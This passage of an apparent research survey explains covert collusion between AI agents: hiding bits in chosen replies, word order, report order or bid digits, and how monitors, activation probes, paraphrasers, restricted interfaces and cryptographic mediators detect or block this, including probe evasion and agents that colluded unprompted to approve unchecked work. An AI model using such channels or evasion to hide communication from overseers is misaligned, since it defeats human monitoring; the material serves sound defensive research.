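These limits apply however much computing power the monitor has. Vaikuntanathan and Zamir's hidden conversations escape detection by a monitor that also knows the agents' prompts, but only if the monitor's computing power is limited.

### Catching a sender that chooses among its own replies

The researchers then tested detection on a real model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which is small and open. It read one of 64 made-up incident records and wrote a short report with a fault domain, a severity level and a summary. The prompt told it not to disclose the record's administrative fields. In the leaking version, software drew up to 16 ordinary replies and sent one that a public rule translated into the same value as a private bit from those fields. Over 8,192 test rounds, anyone who knew the rule could recover the bit every time. The reports still led to the right destination 98.6%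 of the time, compared with 98.9% for the honest sender.

Each detector gave the messages a suspicion score. The usual summary of such scores is the AUC, the area under a curve that plots the share of leaking messages caught against the share of honest messages wrongly flagged. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen leaking message scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

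| What the detector used | AUC, one message | AUC, 16 messages |
|---|---|---|
| Structure of the message | 0.504 | – |
| Patterns of characters | 0.490 | – |
| How surprising the text was to the model | 0.496 | – |
| The selection rule | 0.645 | 0.972 |
| The public rule and the true private bits | – | 1.000 |

The generic detectors did no better than guessing, because every message was a reply the honest model might have written. The detector given the selection rule reached an AUC of 0.972 over 16 messages, but at the threshold the researchers had set in advance, it caught only 36 of 64 leaking collections and wrongly flagged one of 64 honest ones. It could also calculate how likely the honest model was to write each message for every possible record, which few real monitors could do.

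That detector worked only because the honest model was itself indiscreet. When the private bit is 0, the leaking sender favours one half of the possible messages, and when it is 1, the other half. If honest messages don't depend on the bit, the two biases cancel out over many records. If they do, part of the bias remains. In the balanced case, where the bit is fair and an ordinary reply matches it half the time, the researchers proved that

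δ = (1 − 2^(−k)) × D

Here k is the number of replies to choose from, δ is the total variation distance between leaking and honest messages, and D measures how strongly honest messages already depend on the bit. In the experiment δ was about 0.189, so no detector that reads a single message can exceed an AUC of 0.671. In 18.8% of honest reports, the model stated at least one administrative value despite the instruction not to. The leak would have been harder to detect if the model had stated these values less often.

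The researchers also tested a sender designed to preserve the overall distribution of messages. It conveyed the bit 97.7% of the time, and the AUC of the detector that knew the selection rule fell to 0.540 over 16 messages.

In this experiment, the private bit changed from record to record. If it were a lasting fact, such as a diagnosis, either sender would repeat the same signal, and a monitor that knew the public rule would detect it within a few rounds. The results come from one small model and one synthetic task, but the theorem about the range of possible leakage doesn't depend on the model or the task.

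### How little agents have to send to stay hidden

Agents can make detection harder by sending less hidden information. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* describes a threshold rate, in hidden bits per round, above which detection becomes feasible. Below that rate, agents can keep their messages so close to normal that no black-box test with a fixed false-alarm rate does meaningfully better than chance. The paper has not yet measured the threshold, but its argument shows why a monitor's failure to find hidden messages does not prove there are none.

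The threshold depends on how much of the traffic the monitor sees. If it sees a share ρ of the colluders' messages, and those messages are independent, the relative entropy available to it falls in proportion. Pinsker's inequality contains a square root, so seeing only a quarter of the messages halves the monitor's maximum advantage. The threshold also depends on the agents' tools. An agent that can hide information in its searches, code and timing can spread the same payload more thinly. The paper states that this lowers the threshold, but its reasoning implies that the threshold rises, because agents with more places to hide information can send more before a monitor has a chance of detecting it.

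When agents hide information with an imperfect method, evidence accumulates across messages. The relative entropy per message typically grows with the square of the amount hidden, so if agents hide r bits in each of n messages, they send nr bits in total and the monitor's evidence grows as nr². To keep that evidence constant, they have to reduce r as n grows. The total payload then increases only with the square root of n, so sending four times as many messages only doubles it. Agents with a perfectly secure method avoid this limit because their messages add no evidence.

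The payload can be very small. On the procurement platform, two bits are enough to choose the next winner from four suppliers. A monitor that looks only at how the agents write may never collect enough evidence to detect such a short message, but monitoring can also cover which suppliers win.

### Judging messages by their effects

One way to judge a message by its effects is the comparison mentioned earlier between a receiver that knows the code and a trusted model that doesn't. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* calls the trusted model the "sentinel" and the difference the steganographic gap. The paper generalises the usable information described earlier, so that it measures improvement in decisions instead of reduction in surprise:

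gap = (receiver's gain from the message) − (sentinel's gain from the message)

Suppose a supplier's agent earns 8 points if it correctly guesses which of four contracts a competitor will leave to it, and nothing otherwise. Without a message, it is right 25% of the time and earns 2 points on average. After reading the competitor's note about delivery dates, it is right 95% of the time and averages 7.6 points, a gain of 5.6. A sentinel that reads the same note is right 30% of the time, so its average rises from 2 to 2.4, a gain of 0.4. The agent gains 5.2 points more than the sentinel, and the note's content about delivery dates doesn't explain the difference.

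Dineen and colleagues in effect made this kind of comparison when they tested receivers with and without a memory of earlier rounds, and accuracy differed by more than 70 percentage points.

This approach works without a model of normal messages, which the procurement platform's operator doesn't have. But the operator must know what the receiver is trying to achieve and be able to estimate how it would have acted without the message. The operator also needs a sentinel about as capable as the receiver, because a receiver with more market knowledge might make better use of a plain message. A receiver that stores a secret for later shows no gap until it acts.

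*Colosseum* (2026) looks at the outcome for the whole group. It gives agents cooperative tasks with an explicit joint objective, so an auditor can calculate their regret, or how far the result falls short of the best one available. For example, if a team could have completed a set of deliveries for $100 but spent $112, its regret is $12. The framework combines such measures with a language model's reading of the agents' messages to each other. The researchers also tested two remedies, auditing the secret channel and verifying the colluders' claims, and both significantly reduced collusion.

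Regret can reveal collusion even if the auditor never finds the channel, but it can't show that collusion is the cause, because an incompetent team also falls short of the best result. It also misses leaks that don't harm the task. The assistant that copied a private bit into its message chose every destination correctly, so its regret was zero. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* predicts that such methods will work well when coordination visibly distorts outcomes and poorly when a low-rate channel barely affects them.

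*Audit the Whisper* (Tailor, 2025) looks for links between words and outcomes over many runs. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, describe it as a combination of text-based tests over repeated runs with fixed groups of agents. One of its signals is mutual information across runs. For example, one supplier's agent might sign off with "Regards" in some auctions and "Best wishes" in others, and a particular competitor might nearly always win after "Regards". This pattern would be visible across a hundred auctions but not in a single transcript. To check whether it is due to chance, an auditor can shuffle which sign-offs are paired with which winners and see how often the shuffled data show an equally strong link.

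A fresh key for every auction would defeat that test. Anyone without the key would see no relation between the sign-off and the winner, just as I(M;U) was zero in the one-time-pad example. The pattern of winners might still reveal the collusion, for instance if two suppliers took turns winning with suspicious regularity. *Audit the Whisper* also uses environments without tools, and its adversary varies its code only within a fixed family of schemes, so its results may not carry over to agents that invent new schemes.

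### What a monitor would have to know

A monitor with access to the agents themselves can do more. Motwani and colleagues prove that steganography is detectable with grounding functions, which relate an agent's messages to its knowledge. But *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* notes that a monitor needs that knowledge to use these functions.

The two warehouse agents described earlier, which reported shelf space through the word order of a polite phrase, show roughly how this works. A monitor with access to the amount of shelf space can see that the word order depends on it. The ordinary meaning of the words doesn't explain this, so the phrase must have acquired another meaning.

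The monitor needs nearly complete knowledge. If the agents also used a key, a monitor that knew the shelf but not the key would see no pattern. The theorem therefore doesn't conflict with the argument that black-box training can miss hidden messages, because it assumes the monitor has information that the trainer in that argument lacks.

Few operators have that much information, especially about the knowledge stored in a model's weights. A monitor would also need to decide what counts as the ordinary reason for each message. An agent that always tells the truth can still send a signal by choosing which fact to mention first, and checking each statement's literal meaning would not reveal it.

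### Reading activations with probes

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input and looks for a pattern associated with some behaviour. With a probe, nobody has to write down everything an agent knows. Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, applied probes to groups of agents and built a benchmark, NARCBench, to test the probes.

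They trained the probes on committee meetings. Four agents discussed a choice between two options and then voted. In half the runs, two of them had secret instructions to push for the worse option and a private channel in which to plan. In one scenario, a hospital committee had to decide who should receive a liver, and the two colluders had to argue for the patient favoured by a large donor. The researchers recorded each agent's activations in the middle layers of the model at the last token of its public messages. They then found the direction d in the space of activations that best separated colluders from honest agents. An agent's score is the position of its activations z along that direction:

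s = z · d

The remaining problem is to combine four scores into one verdict about the group. One method takes the highest score. Another takes the average of the two highest scores and subtracts the average of the two lowest. If the scores are 2.4, 0.1, 0 and −0.1, the first method gives 2.4 and the second 1.3. If they are 1.5, 1.5, 0 and 0, both give 1.5. The first method reacts more strongly to a single conspicuous agent, while the second relies on there being two colluders. A third method instead measures how similar the agents' full activations are to each other, on the theory that encoding and decoding a secret changes how an agent processes the conversation. None of the five methods Rose and colleagues tried was best in every case, and they know of no test that is best for every group size and signal strength.

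They tested the trained probes on two kinds of unfamiliar collusion. One set had six types of task, including sabotaged code reviews, stock manipulation and slanted news coverage. The other was a game of blackjack in which one agent counted cards and used ordinary table talk to tell a partner when to bet more. The two invented a new code before each of the 20 games. This table gives the AUC of the weakest and strongest of the five methods for each model:

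| Model | Committee votes (familiar) | Six other types of task | Blackjack with a hidden code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.97–1.00 | 0.73–0.93 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Qwen3 32B | 1.00 | 0.48–0.88 | 0.99–1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0.95–1.00 | 0.58–0.86 | 0.76–1.00 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.91–1.00 | 0.56–0.72 | 0.40–0.99 |

The blackjack results are striking because a monitor that read the same table talk failed. Oxford Engineering's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?* reports that Claude Sonnet 5, asked to look for suspicious behaviour, marked every game as collusion, including the honest ones. A Claude Sonnet model that had seen examples from the probes' training data still caught only 11 of the 20 colluding games.

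The upper end of each range overstates how well the probes would work in practice, however, because an operator has to choose a method before knowing which will work. With GPT-OSS, the AUC could be 0.99 or 0.40, depending on the method. Larger groups also made detection harder outside blackjack. When two of eight agents colluded, the best method reached only 0.64 on the six other types of task.

A method with a high AUC can also miss most collusion when its false-alarm rate is kept low. On those tasks, with Llama and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the best method caught 38% of the colluding runs. In the earlier payoff example, agents gained from hiding as long as p − q stayed below two thirds. Here it would be 0.37, so they would still gain. If one run in a thousand involved collusion, only about 4% of the runs the method flagged would be real cases. The 1% figure is rough because this part of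 the benchmark has only 36 honest runs. In blackjack, by contrast, the similarity method caught every colluding game without a false alarm.

### An instruction to collude or a decision to collude

In NARCBench, every colluder had an instruction to collude and no honest agent did. A probe could therefore score perfectly by detecting the instruction, whatever the agent then did. Rose and colleagues varied the names, wording and style of the prompts, and they checked that a probe could not separate two random halves of the honest agents. But no agent in either half had a secret instruction, so that check can't rule this out.

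To test this directly, Mohsin and Rahman added agents that received the same instruction as the colluders but refused it. They ran 2,500 committee episodes with Qwen3-14B and a further 1,476 in which agents reviewed code. A probe trained in the same way as Rose and colleagues' did no better than chance at distinguishing colluders from refusers, with an AUC of 0.46. Another published type of detector, which looks for unusual activations, flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers.

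The researchers then trained a stronger probe, with refusers included as examples of innocent agents. It caught 86% of attempted collusion before the vote, with false alarms in 1% of innocent episodes. But the refusers' prompts contained an extra sentence saying that they had declined. When the researchers removed the instructions and private messages from the context and had the model reprocess the same public replies, the probe's AUC for telling colluders from refusers fell from 1.00 to 0.61. On the code reviews and two other models, it fell to between 0.75 and 0.80. The probe had not been trained on such stripped-down inputs, which may explain some of the drop, but it had evidently relied mostly on the instruction.

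Timing can also inflate scores. NARCBench scores its committee episodes after the vote. In Mohsin and Rahman's data, a rule that checked only whether anyone had voted for the colluders' option reached an AUC of 0.99 after the vote but was useless before it. A monitor that reads only public messages had little to find before the vote in 57% of attempts, because no colluder had publicly argued for the target option.

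To look for signs of the decision to collude, the researchers gave agents the same invitation and let each choose whether to accept. They trained a probe to separate the agents that joined from those that refused. The probe can't rely on the invitation, because both groups received it. With the invitation removed, the probe still separated colluders from refusers with an AUC of 0.73. It detected 45% of attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate, and more training examples didn't help. The decision therefore leaves some trace in the activations, but nobody has yet built a dependable alarm from it.

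A probe that detects an instruction can still help a monitor that can't see the instruction, for example after an outsider has slipped one into an agent's input. Mohsin and Rahman also fine-tuned agents to pursue a collusive goal that no prompt mentioned. Their stronger probe ranked these agents above honestly trained ones with an AUC of 0.995. At its earlier threshold, it flagged all the colluding runs but also 21% to 28% of the innocent ones, so an operator would first have to reset the threshold. The researchers acknowledge that the probe may have reacted to traces of the training text instead of the goal.

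None of this shows what the probes detected in the blackjack games, which Mohsin and Rahman didn't test. The card counter and its partner had secret instructions and a code in their context, and the honest players did not. The near-perfect scores could reflect encoding and decoding, as Rose and colleagues believe, or only the presence of those instructions. Testing players who received the code but declined to use it would help separate the two explanations.

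The evidence for detection is weakest when nobody asked the agents to collude. Rose and colleagues recreated an experiment by Shi and colleagues in which two agents check each other's work, but a bug prevents them from sending enough of it to check. In 229 of 480 rounds, at least one agent approved the work anyway, and only two of those rounds contained any open mention of colluding. Three of the five detection methods did no better than chance, and the best reached 0.73. Some of these agents may have just judged badly rather than colluded. In the episodes that Shi and colleagues released, the agents discussed their collusion openly. Mohsin and Rahman's probe performed at chance on those episodes, while a simple classifier based on word counts reached 0.89. An operator therefore has reason to keep reading the messages even if it can also read the activations.

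Agents may also try to evade a probe. When Mohsin and Rahman told their colluding agents about the probe and instructed them to evade it, the share of attempts it caught fell from 87% to 55%, though resetting the threshold recovered much of the loss. Mohsin and Rahman did not test agents trained to evade the probe.

### Agents that belong to different organisations

Probes require the activations of every agent in the group. A company that runs all its own agents can realistically get these, as can a developer testing a model before release or anyone who uses open models. The operator of the procurement platform can't use probes this way because it has no access to the activations of the suppliers' agents.

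A provider could run probes on behalf of its customers. If two suppliers rented the same model, their provider would have both agents' activations, but it would also have to know that the agents were in the same auction. Mohsin and Rahman cite work by Makins and colleagues in which several copies of a model divided an attack among themselves. Monitors that checked one copy at a time missed the attack unless the defender knew which copies belonged together.

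If the suppliers used different providers, no single party would have all the activations. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* suggests that organisations could give auditors limited access to activations through a controlled interface. Each model would need its own probe, as in the work of Rose and colleagues, who trained a separate one for each of their four models. Someone would then have to put the scores on a common scale. Thresholds also shift between tasks. When Mohsin and Rahman moved a probe from committee votes to code reviews, its false-alarm rate rose from 1% to 2.5%. When they moved one from code reviews to committee votes, the rate rose to 4%. All the suppliers, including any that were colluding, would have to agree to these arrangements.

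## Rewriting and restricting what models may send

An operator can disrupt hidden messages without finding them or knowing K, the agents' shared knowledge, much as the censor did when he changed "dead" to "deceased" in a telegram. The operator can rewrite the agents' messages, restrict them to what the task requires, or remove the tools and knowledge that hidden messages depend on.

### What survives a change of wording

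Motwani and colleagues treat a message as the result of two random draws, first of a meaning and then of a wording for it. An ideal paraphraser keeps the meaning and draws a new wording independently of the old one, which destroys anything the sender hid in the wording.

Their Theorem 4 limits what can remain. After paraphrasing, the payload M can reach the receiver only through the meaning, so if U′ is the paraphrased message,

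I(M;U′) ≤ H(φ)

The right-hand side is the semantic entropy, which measures the uncertainty about which meaning the model will express. Suppose an agent accepts half of the requests it receives, refuses a quarter and asks for more time on the rest. Its semantic entropy is 1.5 bits, so at most 1.5 bits per reply can get through, however many ways it can say yes. The same limit applies to I(M;U′|K), because even a receiver with the key cannot recover a distinction that the paraphraser has erased.

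The theorem's inequality sets only an upper limit, so it would hold even if paraphrasing removed every hidden bit. It therefore doesn't prove that anything gets through, although the theorem's heading states that semantic entropy "exists despite paraphrasing". Motwani and colleagues give a separate reason to expect some capacity to remain: agents often choose what to say as well as how to say it.

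Suppose an agent has to pass on five independent reports and can choose their order. There are 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 possible orders, so the choice can carry up to log₂ 120, or about 6.9 bits. A paraphraser that rewords each report without moving it leaves this information intact. If honest agents order their reports at random, a colluding agent can use an encrypted payload to determine the order, and its messages will look just as random. One message could then identify which of four suppliers should win next, and five could carry a 30-bit price floor.

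If the reports must be in alphabetical order, only one order is possible, so the order carries no information. But if the agent also chooses which five of eight equally relevant reports to send, it has 56 possible selections, which can encode 5.8 bits. Rewording and sorting the reports don't remove this information, so the operator would also have to determine which reports are sent.

Motwani and colleagues point out that the order in which an agent carries out its tasks may depend on outside events the monitor can't see. The order of its reports can then be useful, for example by showing which delivery arrived first, but the monitor couldn't tell this apart from a code. Changing the meaning of messages can also leave agents with different records of the same conversation, which may cause mistakes later.

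The limit also depends on how the sender behaves. If honest agents always use alphabetical order, their order has no entropy. A colluding agent could still use all 120 orders, though, and a paraphraser that preserved order would let them through. Non-alphabetical orders would be easy to notice, so paraphrasing works better alongside a monitor that checks whether the content of the messages is normal.

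Motwani and colleagues argue that in practice agents can never reach the limit on average, because encoding methods are imperfect and language is ambiguous. For example, a receiver may not be able to tell whether "she has wings" describes a bird or is a metaphor. Neither problem is much of an obstacle with the five reports, because their order is unambiguous and easy to read.

### How well real paraphrasers work

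In practice, a paraphraser is usually another language model, and it has to determine what counts as meaning. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* includes instructions for a paraphraser meant to remove hidden messages. The paraphraser must replace the word choice, sentence structure, punctuation and formatting, but keep every fact, along with the hedging, tone and intent. A figure of "roughly 37%", for example, must keep both its value and its degree of uncertainty.

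These instructions preserve useful content, but they can also preserve hidden information. In the loan experiment described earlier, the tone of a summary conveyed the applicant's nationality, so a paraphraser that preserved tone would probably have preserved the signal. Numbers can carry hidden information too. If any whole percentage from 36% to 39% would be an honest estimate, the choice among the four can carry up to 2 bits.

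Light rewording may not remove a signal, even one carried by the wording. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) found that hidden text remained readable when decoding started partway through a message, and concluded that "significant paraphrasing is required as a defense". Paraphrasing also failed to stop some of the signals developed by the models in Mathew and colleagues' study and the agents in Dineen and colleagues' study.

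Zhou and May (2026) found in *Conceptual Steganography* that information carried by the broad pattern of a model's reasoning survived strong paraphrasing better than information carried by keywords. A paraphraser that took account of the encoding strategy removed much of the information carried by the pattern. This defence requires the defender to know the method but not the key, which is a reasonable requirement under Kerckhoffs's principle. It helps less against agents that invent their own method.

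Paraphrasing also delays every message and can introduce errors. It is a poor fit for code, contracts and other text whose exact wording matters. The operator must also be able to trust the paraphraser, since one that colluded with the agents could hide a message in its own choice of words.

### Letting through only what the task needs

*Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* tests a stricter defence, the canonical task interface, on the sender described earlier that leaked a private bit by choosing among its own incident reports. The receiver used only each report's fault domain and severity, which together determine one of 16 destinations. The interface reads these fields with the receiver's own parser, then replaces the whole message with a fixed text for that destination, or with a rejection notice if the fields are invalid. Only 17 different messages can therefore reach the receiver.

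The receiver acts exactly as it would have without the interface, because the fixed text leads to the same destination as the original message, even when the sender made a mistake. The researchers confirmed this in all 57,344 comparisons. The share of private bits that the original decoding rule recovered fell from 100% to 49.95%, which is what guessing would achieve.

A choice among 17 possible messages could still carry about 4 bits. The interface gives a stronger guarantee than this limit alone because each incident has a correct destination. If an incident belongs at destination 5 and the sender directs it there, the receiver gets the same text whether the private bit is 0 or 1. The sender can reveal the bit only by misdirecting some incidents.

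Let R be the correct destination, C the text that the receiver gets, and ε the share of incidents that the sender misdirects. If the private bit B is equally likely to be 0 or 1 for every destination, then

I(B;C|R) ≤ 2ε

To leak the whole bit every time, a sender would have to misdirect half of all incidents, for instance every incident whose bit is 1. In the experiment, the leaking sender misdirected 115 of 8,192 incidents, or 1.4%, so the interface let through at most 0.028 bits per message. The limit holds even if the sender and receiver share a key, because the sender would still have to make the mistakes, even though a key could hide what each one meant.

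When the limit covers everything private in the record, rather than one balanced bit, it is 0.163 bits per message at this error rate, so a 30-bit payload would need more than 180 messages. To send the payload faster, an agent would have to make more mistakes, which the operator could find by checking a sample of destinations, without looking for a code.

The guarantee requires trusted software that the sender can't control or bypass. It covers only the messages' content, so the interface would have to control their timing separately.

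This kind of interface suits tasks where the operator can list every answer the receiver might need. The limit of 2ε also requires a correct answer that doesn't depend on the private information. Sorting documents, reporting stock levels and checking claims against fixed rules may all qualify. A procurement platform could give its agents a bidding form, but no single price is the correct bid. If bids may be any whole number of dollars from $100,000 to $200,000, each can carry up to 16.6 bits. Restricting bids to steps of $1,000 lowers this to 6.7 bits but makes prices less precise.

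Open-ended work would lose much more. The sender in the experiment also wrote a one-sentence summary of each incident, which the interface discarded. The receiver never used it, but an engineer might need to know that a fault began just after a software update. Negotiation, advice and research depend on such information, which nobody can list in advance. *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* excludes receivers that need free text. An operator could pass the fixed text to the other agent and the free text only to its staff, but they would then have to read it.

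### Removing tools, knowledge and randomness

Operators can also make it harder for agents to build a hidden channel by restricting their tools. Motwani and colleagues point out that agents can use external tools to learn about steganography, encrypt messages and communicate through extra channels. They suggest allowing access only to trusted services whose integrity the operator can verify. This should help most against methods that models can't carry out without tools. GPT-4, for example, couldn't encrypt messages without them.

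An approved service can also become a channel, as OpenAI's package repository did, so an operator has to control what agents can write through each service as well as which services they can use. Restricting tools doesn't stop agents from using simple codes like those that Dineen and colleagues' agents learned, because these codes don't require tools.

Developers can also remove material about steganography from the training data. Motwani and colleagues consider this one of the simplest ways to reduce a model's ability to use it, but note that complete filtering is difficult and can make the model worse at other things. Models can still work out facts that their training data doesn't state, or learn a method from instructions they receive while running. Machine unlearning, which tries to remove particular knowledge from a trained model, is a possible alternative.

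Ordinary further training can sometimes remove a hidden encoding by accident. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* reports that after two 8-billion-parameter models were trained further on 7,000 harmless examples, a decoder got only 50% of the hidden bits right, no better than guessing. But this was one scheme that researchers had trained into small models, and removing it doesn't show that the models couldn't learn another. Motwani and colleagues cite evidence that further training may not reliably remove backdoors, and suggest checking where a model's weights came from.

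Randomness is harder to remove. Without it, agents can't use the most secure steganographic methods, but they also can't do legitimate tasks that depend on it, such as joint calculations on private data. Motwani and colleagues suggest that trusted tools could handle those tasks. However, under their Theorem 3, an agent can sample from any distribution without a source of randomness if its inputs are sufficiently unique.

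The proof uses a cryptographic hash function, which turns any input into a number that looks random. Suppose an agent hashes the order number and time in its input, scales the result to lie between 0 and 1, and replies "Confirmed" if it is below 0.7 and "Agreed" otherwise. At 09:14:07 the result might be 0.63, so the agent would send "Confirmed". One second later it might be 0.91, and the agent would send "Agreed". Over many different inputs, the agent would send "Confirmed" about 70% of the time without drawing a random number, so a language model could do this even at a temperature of zero.

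A suitable hash function needs logic gates whose number grows only in proportion to the length of the input. In the proof, therefore, the network's early layers compute the hash and its later layers turn the result into a sample from the desired distribution.

This assumes that the early layers can perform the calculation. A low gate count helps, but a network also has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can carry out in sequence. The proof shows that suitable weights could exist in a large enough network, but not that training would find them. The calculation also depends on the inputs, so an agent that received the same input twice would produce the same number twice.

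Theorem 3 means an operator can't assume that setting the temperature to zero removes randomness. But a monitor that has the model's weights and complete inputs can repeat the calculation and get the same numbers, so the theorem doesn't show that two agents can create a one-time pad that such a monitor couldn't reproduce.

### What cryptographers had to trust

Cryptographers have also tried to design protocols (agreed procedures for exchanging messages) that prevent hidden communication. Alwen, Katz and colleagues explain in *Collusion-Free Multiparty Computation in the Mediated Model* that, if one-way functions exist, no ordinary protocol whose messages have any entropy can do this. Each solution therefore adds something that the parties have to trust.

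In 2005, Matt Lepinski, Silvio Micali and abhi shelat designed protocols that left each party only one valid message at every step, so the others would notice if anyone sent a different one. Such a protocol could stop poker players from secretly telling each other their cards. But the protocols relied on physical equipment such as sealed envelopes, and players could still hide information during set-up, before they received their cards.

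In *Collusion-Free Protocols in the Mediated Model*, Alwen, shelat and Visconti replaced the physical equipment with a mediator that filters and re-randomises every message. Alwen, Katz and colleagues then extended the approach to any joint calculation. Their mediator never shows one party's messages to another. It sends each party a separate commitment, the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope, and at the end each party learns only its own result. Apart from what the results reveal, colluders can convey only one bit per run, by choosing whether anyone quits.

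The guarantee against collusion holds only if the mediator is honest. A dishonest mediator could carry messages between the parties, although the protocol would keep its ordinary security. Alwen, Katz and colleagues compare the arrangement to an auction run by Maccabi, an Israeli health fund. The bidding insurance companies sat in separate rooms while an auctioneer went from one to the next, reporting the results of each round and collecting new bids. A server could have done the auctioneer's job. The operator of a procurement platform is in a similar position, but no mediator can remove a code from results that it has to announce, so if the operator announces every bid, two suppliers can still signal with the last digits.

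Ciampi, Lu and Zikas (2020), in *Collusion-Preserving Computation without a Mediator*, replaced the mediator with trusted hardware, which requires an honest manufacturer. Their protocol loses its protection against collusion if a party quits, so they added deposits that make quitting unprofitable.

In *Cryptographic Reverse Firewalls*, Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz consider a user whose computer may be compromised. A reverse firewall sits between that computer and the outside world and rewrites the computer's messages. In Simmons's example, a sender hides a bit by choosing between two ciphertexts that decrypt to the same message. A firewall that replaces the chosen ciphertext with one picked at random from the two destroys that bit.

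The firewall doesn't need any of the user's secrets. If the computer works properly, the protocol is secure without the firewall. If the computer is compromised, at least one firewall must work correctly, and the user can connect several in a row in case some fail. *Guarding the Signal* (2025) applied the method to secure messaging.

In *Steganography-Free Zero-Knowledge*, Abdolmaleki, Fleischhacker and colleagues found a way for an observer to prevent hidden communication by only reading messages. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Such proofs need randomness, so instead of removing it, the protocol has the two parties fix their random choices during a set-up phase. After that, if there is only one piece of secret evidence for the statement, they can't feasibly produce more than one exchange that the observer would accept.

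At least one of the two parties must be honest during set-up. Abdolmaleki and colleagues proved that this requirement is unavoidable except for statements that are easy to check without a proof. The method could protect a server that was clean at set-up and later caught a virus. In *Unique NIZKs and Steganography Detection*, Quach, Tyner and Wichs (2025) based a related kind of proof on a different mathematical assumption and used it to build a general system for detecting hidden leaks by passive monitoring.

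These methods don't transfer easily to ordinary language. A reverse firewall can replace a ciphertext with an exact equivalent, but two sentences rarely mean exactly the same thing. Paraphrasing therefore only approximates a reverse firewall, while a canonical interface comes much closer to one.

In principle, a proof could also show that a message is exactly what a particular model produces from a particular prompt and fixed random choices. This would catch the sender that generated up to 16 replies and selected one, because only one reply would be valid, but it would not catch a model that had learned to encode the payload itself, because its valid reply would already contain the payload.

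### Comparing the defences

| Defence | What it assumes | What it guarantees | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing | A trusted paraphraser that keeps nothing of the old wording | No more than the semantic entropy gets through | Delay, errors and loss of exact wording |
| Canonical interface | Trusted software and a correct answer for each message | Leakage of a balanced bit is at most twice the error rate | No free text |
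| Fewer tools and less training data | Agents can't find or learn a substitute | Nothing firm, but advanced methods become harder | Less capable agents |
| No random numbers | Agents can't calculate their own | Nothing firm | Loss of legitimate uses |
| Mediator | An honest mediator | One bit per run beyond the results | All messages pass through one party |
| Reverse firewall | At least one correct firewall if the computer is compromised | A compromised computer can't leak information through the protocol | A protocol designed for rewriting |
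| Random choices fixed in advance | At least one honest party during set-up | An observer detects hidden messages sent after set-up | A set-up phase and extra computation |

The operator of the procurement platform could combine several of these measures by accepting bids only on a form with prices in steps of $1,000, collecting them all before a deadline, and announcing only the winner. It could also answer suppliers' questions itself, so that no agent's free text reached a competitor. Two colluding agents could then communicate through the platform only by influencing who won. If the operator had to publish every bid, each price could again carry up to 6.7 bits.

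All of this works only if the agents have no other way to communicate. Maccabi's bidders had to be searched for mobile phones before their auction began.
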